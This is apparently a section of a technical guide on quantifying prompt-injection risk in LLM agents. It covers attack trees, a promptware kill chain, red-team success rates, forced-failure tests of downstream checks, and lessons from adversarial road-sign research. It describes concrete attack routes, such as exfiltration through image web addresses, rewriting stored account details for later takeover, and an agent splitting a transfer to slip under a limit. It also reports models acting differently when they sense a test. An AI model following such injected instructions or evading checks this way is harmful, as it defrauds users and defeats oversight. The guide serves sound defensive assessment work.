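They tried this on a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five, all running GPT-4o-mini. In the trip planner, a planted instruction sent the research agent to a malicious website, where hidden text put a location chosen by the attacker into the traveller's itinerary. The email responder's reply to the attacker's first message contained one agent's hidden instructions. The attacker used them to write a second message, and the reply to that listed the subjects, senders and opening words of sensitive emails.

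The graphs contained every step of both attacks. This was close to guaranteed, because the team had written the rules to describe those attacks. The team did not test whether ATAG could find an attack nobody had in mind, and they left larger applications to future work.

The trip planner's graph also lacks its first link. The attacker adds the instruction to the traveller's own request, but the graph has no fact or rule for how a stranger could do that. MulVAL's rule for remote attacks on network services, by contrast, requires that the attacker can reach the target. The weakness database also records which tools an agent had and with what permissions, but the facts that go into the graph include only the model, the attack and its effects. Because a model's failure rate changes so much with its tools, an assessor should treat these facts as leads for testing, not as findings about the configured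 system.

Van hamme and colleagues instead drew attack trees by hand. They studied OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, in an imagined deployment where a lone developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query the live customer database. They identified nine harms and rated eight of them high-impact.

In the harm Van hamme and colleagues examined most closely, a malicious customer emails an attachment with hidden instructions and obtains other customers' records. The attack succeeds only if the attacker redirects the agent and the data leaves the system. They calculated the risk at 9, the top of their scale. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocked the route that used a command to upload the data, but the risk stayed at 9 because the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and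 can email the records. The agent can also put the data into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and Telegram fetches the image without anyone clicking. They calculated that the risk would fall to 3 only with both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on web addresses in replies. The likelihood of a successful injection stayed high throughout because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

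Another of their trees has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". Customers with confirmed bookings get cancellation notices, and the payment system starts issuing refunds. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent can't work without the database. A read-only database account reduced the score from 6 to 3, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the developer asked, which the score doesn't take into account.

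All these scores come from expert judgement on a three-step scale. The study covers only one agent, OpenClaw, and reports no attacks on a running copy of it. Its finding about the sandbox is still solid, because it depends on where each tool runs, which anybody can check, and not on how often the injection succeeds. The scores are much less reliable. For example, the 6 for corrupted bookings uses the impact rating for a deliberate attack, but the study's table lists accidental corruption one step lower, which would make the score 4.

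### A checklist for missed steps

Some researchers use the word "promptware" for prompts that work like malware once an application's model reads them. The promptware kill chain divides such an attack into seven stages. An assessor can check a finished drawing against these stages for missing steps.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets text in front of the model | Every source the model reads, including images and file names |
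| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to ignore its rules | Rules that only the prompt or the model's training enforces |
| Reconnaissance | Uses the model to find out what tools and data are available | Replies and error messages that outsiders can see |
| Persistence | Leaves text that the model will read again later | Long-term memory, mailboxes, shared documents |
| Command and control | Makes the model fetch fresh instructions | Persistence combined with internet access |
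| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, users or systems | Shared storage, outgoing messages, broad permissions |
| Actions on objective | Causes the harm | Every tool with an effect outside the conversation |

Few attacks need all seven. Reconnaissance is unnecessary when the attacker already knows the target, and command and control depends on persistence.

Researchers have sorted 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 into these stages. A case-by-case count shows that 22 went through at least four stages, compared with "at least twenty-one" in the published summary. None went through more than five. The share that went through at least four rose from 0 of 3 cases in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from January 2025 to January 2026.

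The rise is weaker evidence of growing danger than it looks. In 33 of the 36 cases the attack included initial access, privilege escalation and a final action, so reaching four stages usually means adding only one more. Many of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have an incentive to publish longer and more striking chains. Seventeen attacks left something behind for the model to read later, and 11 spread beyond their starting point. These counts are more useful to an assessor because a test of one prompt and one reply would miss both kinds of step.

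In Cline's case, the rows on persistence and lateral movement would have led an assessor to examine storage shared between jobs, including the cache. No row leads to the token that staff failed to revoke, because the stages describe only what an attacker does. The checklist therefore supplements the method of working back from the harm.

### Common mistakes in the drawing

An assessor who starts from the model tends to list things the model might do wrong and attach a harm to each, which usually produces a drawing in which every route passes through the model. A quick test is to cross out the model's failure and see whether the top event can still happen. In the Cline tree, the top event can still happen through the laptop.

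Schneier describes an attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program, which showed that key length, which users worried about, hardly mattered. An attacker could record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer far more easily than break the encryption. A team that reports only its model's resistance to injection may be making the same mistake as those users, particularly if outsiders can reach the same tools or credentials by other means.

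A drawing can also have too much detail. Nobody can find separate evidence for 68,364 edges, and a tree with hundreds of guesses is no more accurate than one with ten. A link is worth splitting if its parts have different owners, need different evidence or belong to different routes. "The attacker alters the cache" is worth two entries, because Cline chose to share the cache and GitHub set the deletion schedule. With a single entry, GitHub's change of schedule would have had no obvious place on the drawing. "The model follows the instruction" can stay as one entry, since one test measures all of it.

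Simplifying a drawing can bias the risk estimate in either direction, depending on what the assessor removes. Removing a link under an AND makes the estimate too high, because it assumes that the link always succeeds. The estimate is too low if the assessor removes a branch under an OR, since that assumes nobody will ever take it, and nothing in the drawing shows that a route is missing.

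## Estimating how often the model fails under attack

In the Cline tree, the model's failure was a single entry, "the model follows an instruction in an issue title". An assessor quantifying such an entry needs the probability that this model, in this configuration, takes the specific action the next link requires, given that the attacker's input has reached the model. For the accounts assistant, that action is a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number. A reply that only promises payment doesn't count, because no later link can use it. Invoices that a spam filter stops don't count either, because the model never reads them.

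A published attack success rate is rarely the failure rate for a particular task, partly because it averages over many tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, failing in 0.5% of attempts. All of its failures came from 13 of the 37 scenarios, so 0.5% is probably too high for a task like the other 24 and too low for many tasks like those 13.

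The failure rate also depends on the setting and the attacker's route. In the same competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.9% of attempts when it called tools and in 16.2% during computer use, when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attackers typed injections directly, but higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content. Invoices are outside content, so a score for typed attacks would be the wrong one to use for the accounts assistant.

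### What counts as a success

An attack in the competition usually had to make the model take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the model's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the conditions on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. That rate is the closer estimate when a clerk reads the assistant's reply before any money moves, because the attack then has to be concealed. If nobody reads the reply, 16% is closer.

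The choice of denominator can change the measured success rate as much as the definition of success does. Participants could see the model's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which fits an attacker who has to experiment on the live system. The 12.8% figure better fits an attacker who can practise on a copy and send only what worked.

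Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for attacks that must succeed in a single turn.

### One attempt or a whole campaign

A rate per attempt says little about an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

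P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, an assistant that resists 98% of malicious invoices (p = 2%) has about an 87% chance of obeying at least one out of 100 (k = 100). Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* presents competition results with the same contrast. Attackers caused about one policy violation per 25 chats, yet they eventually broke all the agents tested.

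The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real attempts are neither. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of the attempts succeeded. Under the formula, the chance of any given scenario surviving all 200 attempts would be less than one in 100 million, but nine of the 40 survived. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would make success by the 200th attempt practically certain under the formula, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

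The main reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks on 100 companies' invoice assistants succeed 2% of the time on average. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working on any assistant, 100 attempts on each will break about 87 of them. If attacks always work on two assistants and never on the other 98, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts on each will break only two. When success rates differ only between targets and each target's rate stays constant, the share of targets broken must fall somewhere between those extremes, with the formula giving the upper limit.

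The true figure can exceed that ceiling if attackers learn which attacks work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An average attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, but an attack that had already worked once was far more likely to succeed. Repeated attempts can also hurt the attacker, because a defender may notice them.

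For these reasons, it is better to measure how often a campaign of repeated attempts succeeds than to calculate it from p, the success rate of a single attempt. Testers can give the attacker a fixed number of attempts in each scenario and count the scenarios in which the model fails. The result applies only to that number of attempts, and extending it to ten times as many is guesswork.

### Fixed attacks or attackers who adjust

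In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define the attacker's aim as finding the text most likely to succeed. A test set gives only the average success rate over the texts it contains. They estimate that there are around 10^250 possible 50-token texts, so no test can try them all. They also find that widely used benchmarks cover only some of the known ways to build an injection, and that attackers in one competition favoured the ways those benchmarks undersample.

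The measured failure rate can depend more on the attacker's strength than on anything else in the test. Anthropic ran two versions of the Shade attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older version but much less safe under the newer one.

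Anthropic calls the newer version a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained both versions on the scenarios used in the test. That is reasonable if the attacker has never seen the target system, but less reassuring for an open-source project like Cline, because anybody could copy its triage workflow and practise on it, as Khan did. Gray Swan also trained the older Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged, so an attacker who trained against the current model might do better still.

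A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, leaving out attackers' failed attempts, and ran them against every model. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of them, compared with 0.5% of attempts in the open competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45%, compared with 8.5%.

Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had little room left to improve on the commonly used robustness tests, and that the company trained an automated attacker in response. An assessor who sees a near-perfect score on an old test should find out how newer attackers fare against the model before relying on that score.

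### The model alone or with its safeguards

If the attack tree has a separate entry for a filter, the model's entry should use the attack success rate without that filter, or the estimate will count the filter twice. If the only available figure covers the model and filter together, the assessor should merge the two entries.

A filter can reduce attack success by very different percentages on different models, so a reduction measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Anthropic's injection probes, for example, inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Under the newer Shade attacker, they cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, a reduction of about 78%. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking, they cut it only from 19.47% to 15.76%, a reduction of about 19%.

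When a classifier detects possible cyber misuse, it can pass a request meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. It failed 9.77% of the time, not far from the 7.03% that VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 system card. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself without failing.

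Those 369 are poor evidence about Fable 5.1's own resistance, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks. Customers get whichever model the classifier selects, so they need the figure for the configured system, which was 9.26% in that test and 2.05% with probes.

### Results from late 2026

The Fable 5.1 figures below come from Anthropic's card of 1 September. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later. "Mixed tasks" means Gray Swan's benchmark of coding, tool use and computer use. The last two columns show results without and with safeguards against injection.

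| Model and setting | Attacks and attempts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 1,804 fixed attacks | 0.1% in one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 1,810 fixed attacks | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Older Shade, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Newer Shade, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
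| Fable 5.1, computer use | Shade, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, browser | Attacks prepared against an older model, 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt ranges from zero to 56.87% across the rows, so a figure for the model is meaningless without the row it came from. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. This does not conflict with the 8.5% figure, because the attacks were different and the 8.5% allows 15 tries.

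The two companies used nearly the same Gray Swan benchmark, so the gap between 1.0% and 8.5% probably reflects a real difference in robustness, though its size is less certain. The Decoder reported Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%, but Anthropic's September card lists 4.8% for the same model, by which time Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Gray Swan's work is also not fully independent of the developers, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition paper.

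Models may also behave differently outside a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Those audits covered general behaviour, not injection specifically, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. A team testing its own system can reduce the problem by placing attacks among ordinary invoices in a copy of the real workflow.

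A published row works best as a starting point for a direct test. Even that test leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates if it has few trials. In Srivastava's invented example, the refund agent failed in 3 of 20 trials, or 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

### When a test finds no failures

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is about 1%, so a model that fails in 1% of attacks would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Showing a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

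In the earlier example, the accounts assistant receives 400 malicious invoices a year. After 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 1%, and at that rate it would request about four bad payments a year.

The bound depends on counting independent trials correctly. In Fable 5.1's browser test with full safeguards, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent would give a bound of about 0.3%. But the ten attempts on each scenario are much alike, so it is safer to count 110 trials. This gives a bound of about 2.7% on the share of similar scenarios that ten attempts would break.

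Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. The red-teamers had developed the test attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks aimed at the newer system might work better. OpenAI similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Estimating without data

Often nobody has tested the configured system, so the assessor has to ask people who know the attacks or the system for estimates. The question should describe an event they can picture and count. For example, the assessor could ask, "Of 100 malicious invoices that reach this assistant, written by a criminal who has never used it, how many would lead it to request payment to the criminal's account?" If the assessor instead asks, "How vulnerable is the assistant?", each person may interpret the question differently.

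Each expert first answers alone, giving a low value, a high value and a best estimate, with reasons. Experts should choose the low and high values so that they are 90% confident the true value lies between them. They then read each other's reasons and revise their answers privately, which keeps a confident or senior colleague from setting the number for the group. It helps to show them the closest measured results, with the denominators, and to ask a few questions with known answers to find out whose ranges are too narrow.

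The assessor can take the median of the experts' best estimates as the central value, but should also carry a low and a high value through the rest of the calculation. If the experts estimate 2%, 5% and 30%, reporting only 5% hides a disagreement that may come from different assumptions about the attacker. If it does, it is better to write two questions, one for each kind of attacker.

The other option is to assume that the model always obeys the attacker, which sets its probability of failure to 1. This is plausible for a persistent attacker, since the newer Shade attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, even with injection probes on. If the risk is acceptable under this assumption, the assessor can stop, because no measurement of the model could raise the risk estimate.

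If the risk is too high, the assessor can work out what failure rate would make it acceptable. In the invoice example, 10% of bad requests get past the checks and each theft costs $5,000, so if the assistant obeyed all 400 malicious invoices in a year, the company would lose $200,000. To keep the loss to $10,000, the company would need an assistant that obeys no more than 5% of them. About 60 independent trials without a failure would support that rate, provided the attacks resemble those the company expects. The assessor can use even a rough calculation like this to decide how large a test is worth running.

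### After a model update or a new tool

An estimate applies only to one configured system, and parts of that system change often. Anthropic published its figures for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version about ten weeks later, on 9 November.

Moving to a more capable model can raise the failure rate. In the coding test with the older attacker, switching from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1 would have raised the rate from 0.3% to 9.26% (both models with thinking on and without probes). An update can also improve one kind of resistance and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. The accounts assistant's owner would welcome that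 update, but anyone assessing how much the model could help a criminal would have to raise their estimate.

The measured failure rate also depends on small settings, such as whether the model uses thinking. Under the newer Shade attacker, Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of attempts with thinking and 40.30% without it. Gray Swan discovered that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed for newer models. An unnoticed change in the default could therefore roughly double or halve the measured rate.

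Giving the model a new tool can make an earlier estimate of its failure rate irrelevant. For example, if the company lets the accounts assistant update suppliers' bank details, a hidden instruction could change a stored account number. Earlier tests counted only calls to the payment tool, so they provide no estimate for this action. Their results may no longer hold for the payment tool either, since access to tools changed how often models broke the rules in Yu and colleagues' bank experiment. The assessor should add the new route to the tree and give the model's step a probability of 1 until somebody tests the new configuration.

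## Estimating what the rest of the system does after the model fails

A model's failure rate under attack shows how many bad actions the rest of the system must handle. P(harm given failure), the middle factor of the loss calculation, is the share of those actions that end in harm. For the accounts assistant, it is the share of bad payment requests that end with money in the attacker's account.

### The forced-failure test

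Testers measure this share with a forced-failure test. They replace the model's output with the action an attacker would want and let the rest of the system run as usual. For the accounts assistant, they would connect a copy of the payment system to a dummy bank and insert a finished payment request, sent with the assistant's credentials. They would then record which component stopped the request, if any did, and how long that took.

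These invented results from 200 forced requests would produce the 10% in the running example:

| Component | Requests that reach it | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool's limit on a single payment | 200 | 20 | 180 (90%) |
| Rule that compares the account number with supplier records | 180 | 100 | 80 (44%) |
| Clerk who reviews new payees | 80 | 60 | 20 (25%) |

Twenty of the 200 requests get through, so the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 15%. The clerk's 25% rate applies only to requests that the first two checks let through. To find out how the clerk would perform if the rule failed, testers would have to rerun the test with the rule switched off.

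The result depends heavily on which actions the testers force. If every request were for $1 million, the limit would stop them all and the testers would learn nothing about the clerk. An attacker who knew the limit would stay below it, and without the 20 oversized requests the estimate rises to 20 of 180, or 11%. The worst action is therefore the most harmful one that the later components might let through. The forced output should also include any text that a person will read, such as a summary calling the invoice routine, because the clerk's decision depends partly on that text.

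An agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else, as Llama 3.1 did when it split a $2,000 transfer in two, and a single fixed request cannot imitate this. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, attributes harm to the agent's whole sequence of actions rather than to any one output. Where an agent can retry, testers can give its tools to a person or another model, instruct them to steal money, and count the sessions that end in a loss.

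Testing the whole system with a well-behaved model barely measures these later links. If the assistant obeyed one malicious invoice in 1,000, testers would need about 60,000 malicious invoices to see 60 bad payment requests. A smaller test could end with no thefts whether the checks were excellent or absent. The company would learn how good its checks were when a model update or a better injection raised the number of bad requests.

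A forced-failure test also needs enough trials. In Srivastava's refund example, testers forced 25 over-limit requests before the owner added the separate server check, and none went through. The 95% interval for the success rate per forced request still reached 13.7%, above the 10% maximum they had set beforehand, so they treated the question as unresolved. After the owner added the check, none of the 60 forced requests went through, and the upper end of the interval fell to 6.0%.

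### What to measure in each kind of component

A permission allows or blocks the same action every time, so one attempt per kind of action is usually enough to test it. Covering every argument of every tool is harder. *AgentCap* (2026) tests a layer outside the model that checks each tool call against a policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents with tools, the layer cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero and against GPT-4o from 45.63% to 5.09%.

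Some of the surviving attacks, on this benchmark and a second one, needed only a misleading reply to succeed, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used an argument the policy did not restrict, or passed a value through a field the policy had not labelled. The zero for GPT-5.4 may therefore partly reflect the model's own resistance to such attacks, and it does not prove that the policy has no gaps. For the accounts assistant, testers should check that the permission to pay a supplier covers the account number as well as the amount.

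For a rule-based check, the assessor needs to know what share of bad requests it blocks and what share of legitimate requests it blocks, since a rule that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first measure. On the second benchmark, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed under attack from 72.96% to 65.37%. *PACE* (2026) tests another layer of this kind and includes something close to a forced-failure test. An automated attacker searched for injections that would achieve 30 goals outside the agent's authority. It achieved 21 without the layer and none with it, and the layer blocked all 157 harmful calls that reached it. Because there were only 30 goals, the 95% interval for the attacker's success rate with the layer extends to 11.4%. The test also leaves out harmful goals within the agent's authority, such as paying a genuine invoice twice.

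Running the same forced failures with a control off and then on shows how much harm the control prevents. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. Those rates suggest that the control prevents 96% of the harm. A more cautious estimate compares the upper limit on the rate of harm with the control to the lower limit without it, and supports a reduction of only 59%.

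Output filters often examine only part of what the model produces. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that judging agents by their text output greatly underestimates the risk, because tool calls, file operations and network requests may leave no trace in the final reply. Testers can send the same dummy secret through every channel, including replies, tool arguments, web addresses and attachments, in plain text and encoded. They should record a miss rate for each channel, because an attacker needs only one that works. If the filter is built on the same model as the agent, the estimate should also account for weaknesses the two share.

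To measure how well human approval works, testers mix bad requests into the genuine ones at the usual workload and record how many bad requests the reviewers catch, how long they take and how many genuine requests they reject. The bad requests have to be rare, because a clerk who finds that every second request is bogus will soon check all of them more carefully than on a normal day. If 1% of requests are bad, a test with 80 bad requests needs 8,000 in total, which may take months. Srivastava gives no credit to reviewers who cannot block or reverse the action, however good they are at spotting errors.

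Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody acts on the alert in time and the action works. The share of failures it contains is therefore

P(detected) × P(staff act in time, given detection) × P(the action works, given both)

Suppose monitoring detects 90% of bad payments, staff act in time on half of those, and the bank stops 80% of the payments staff act on in time. Monitoring then contains 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of the failures. If the accounts assistant had no monitoring before, P(harm given failure) would fall from 10% to 6.4%. The 6.4% figure assumes that the contained failures were as likely to cause harm as the others. If the alerts mostly catch clumsy attempts that the clerk would have rejected anyway, the true figure is higher. Detection alone did little in the Cline case, where the bad release stayed up for hours after a monitoring company had flagged it.

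The assessor also needs to estimate the reach of one failure, which is the most damage it can do before somebody stops it. If the assistant can make five payments an hour of up to $10,000 each, and staff take eight hours to notice, the reach is $400,000. Halving the payment rate or the time to notice would halve the reach. The assessor can measure this time, rather than guess it, by running a drill that repeats the forced failure until somebody shuts the assistant down. It also matters whether staff can undo an action. Srivastava sorts actions by how easily they can be reversed, from those with no outside effect to those that are permanent.

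### Web agents that start an attack without finishing it

Several studies have measured both how often agents begin to follow an attacker and how often the attack reaches its goal. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) placed agents on working copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as posting an issue or a comment. The agent's real user asked for something simple, such as a thumbs-up on an issue, while the attacker planted text telling the agent to do something like delete the whole project. Each agent faced 84 cases. A language model judged whether the attack had diverted the agent, and rule-based checks determined whether the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

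Depending on the model and its set-up, agents began to follow the planted text in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates on both measures, 85.7% and 16.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, without a defensive prompt, began the attack in 53.6% of cases and completed it in 3.6%. If the judge counted every completed attack as started, o1 completed about 19% of the attacks it began and Sonnet 3.7 about 7%. The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that it often clicked on irrelevant things or went back to the user's task. They called this "security through incompetence" and warned that attacks might become more effective as agents improved.

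An assessor should not count this incompetence as a safeguard. Nobody designed it, and a better model could remove it without any change to permissions or filters. The forced-failure test deliberately excludes it by having testers supply a complete action.

Results from 2026 do not settle whether more capable agents have narrowed the gap, because two of the newest models rarely take the first step. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents built on eight models across nine simulated websites. The table shows its results for planted pop-ups.

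| Model | Clicked the planted button | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

There are too few clicks to conclude that an attack on Sonnet 5.5 always succeeds once the agent clicks. Each model faced 900 runs across all five types of attack, so 2.3% of the pop-up runs is at most about 20 and probably far fewer. Some attacks also succeed without a click. When the attacker hid instructions in ordinary page text, 2.2% of attacks on Sonnet 5.5 succeeded although the agent never clicked the planted button. Dividing one rate by the other gives a conditional probability only if every successful attack involves the first event. The two newer models were also much more vulnerable when the attacker added text to the user's own request, with roughly a third or more of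 these attacks succeeding against each model.

A model that follows the attacker more often can still be part of a safer system. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put specially trained images on web pages to make computer-using agents run harmful commands. Across 600 cases with five small open models, the model produced the command in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time, so a ranking by model output alone would have put its system last, but it was the safest of the five because no attack on it reached its goal. Qwen3.5-4B produced the command in 89.2% of cases, and 55.8% of the attacks on it succeeded.

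The agent's software explains only part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Liu and colleagues measured the first figure on stored screenshots and the second on live pages, where changes in layout and compression weakened the images. Much of the later loss again came from incompetence, in the form of mis-clicks and badly ordered steps. In one run where the attack succeeded, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for, so a person who checked only whether the job was finished would not have noticed the attack.

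### What happened when researchers tested the whole car

Researchers studying autonomous driving faced this problem before today's language-model agents existed. Many papers had shown that stickers or altered posters could stop a camera's detection model from recognising a stop sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether the car would then fail to stop. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detection model missed the sign at each distance. They then ran a forced-failure test in a simulator, deleting detections at the measured rates while ordinary tracking, planning and braking software drove the car.

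The five combinations of attack and detection model had overall success rates of 5% to 71% at fooling the model, but none made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked best when the sign was far away. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the attacked models still detected the sign 90% of the time.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide. Against the detection model YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the attack's overall success rate rose from 41% to 62%, while the share of runs with a violation rose from 0% to 100%. When they simulated gentler braking, the original attack also caused violations, in 20% of runs with one tracking setting and 50% with another. The estimate of zero for P(harm given failure) therefore held only for the original attacks and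 one set of driving software. An assessor who measures this probability with one kind of failure cannot safely reuse it for an attack that causes failures at worse moments.

Some of the same researchers later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the stickers on public detection models because the carmakers' own are secret, and tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. Two combinations worked every time, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

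Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they still treated it as present a minute later and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the detection model throughout the approach. However, the one car without this memory also resisted every attack, and the car that failed had it. Differences between the carmakers' detection models probably matter as well. The cars drove at only 5 mph on a sunny rooftop, so the results may not hold on an ordinary road.

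### When a later component makes a small error worse

The memory that protects a car against hidden signs makes it more vulnerable to fake ones, because a single false detection is enough. Suppose the car checks for a sign at five independent moments, and either kind of attack fools the detection model half the time. Hiding a real sign requires fooling the model at all five checks, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%. The car will remember a fake sign if the attack succeeds at least once, with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Wang and colleagues derive this asymmetry mathematically, but their road tests covered only hiding attacks.

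Software agents can cause the same kind of trouble by changing a record that other components rely on. In one of the WASP runs, a user asked an agent based on GPT-4o to upvote a post. A planted link took the agent to the account settings, where it replaced the user's email address with the attacker's. On any site that sends password resets to the stored address and requires no other proof of identity, this one change would let the attacker take over the whole account, even with the reset service working as designed.

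The accounts assistant would have this problem if it could edit supplier records. Changing one supplier's account number would divert every later payment meant for that supplier. The rule that stopped 100 of the 180 forced requests would let these payments through, because the account number on each request would match the one on file. The clerk would not review them either, because the supplier would not be a new payee.

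To find such cases, the assessor lists every record the agent can change and every component that later reads that record without checking it. The forced-failure test then has to continue after the first bad action. Testers change the record, run a month of ordinary invoices through the copy, and count the misdirected payments.

### Estimating severity

Severity in the loss calculation is the average harm from the failures that get through, which may differ from the average harm attackers attempt. If the clerk looks harder at large payments, the successful thefts will be smaller than the rejected ones. If the 20 requests that passed in the invented test averaged $6,250 and the bank usually recovered 20% of the money, the average loss would be the $5,000 in the running example. The recovery belongs in either severity or P(harm given failure), not both.

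Records of past accidents are a weak guide to the amounts, because an attacker will usually choose the largest payment likely to pass. Srivastava also asks for the extra loss against a stated baseline. If clerks working without the assistant would have paid some of the same bogus invoices, the assessor should not attribute those losses to the assistant. Insurance changes who bears a loss, so it should not reduce the severity figure. For harms without a price, such as a privacy breach, the assessor can record how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

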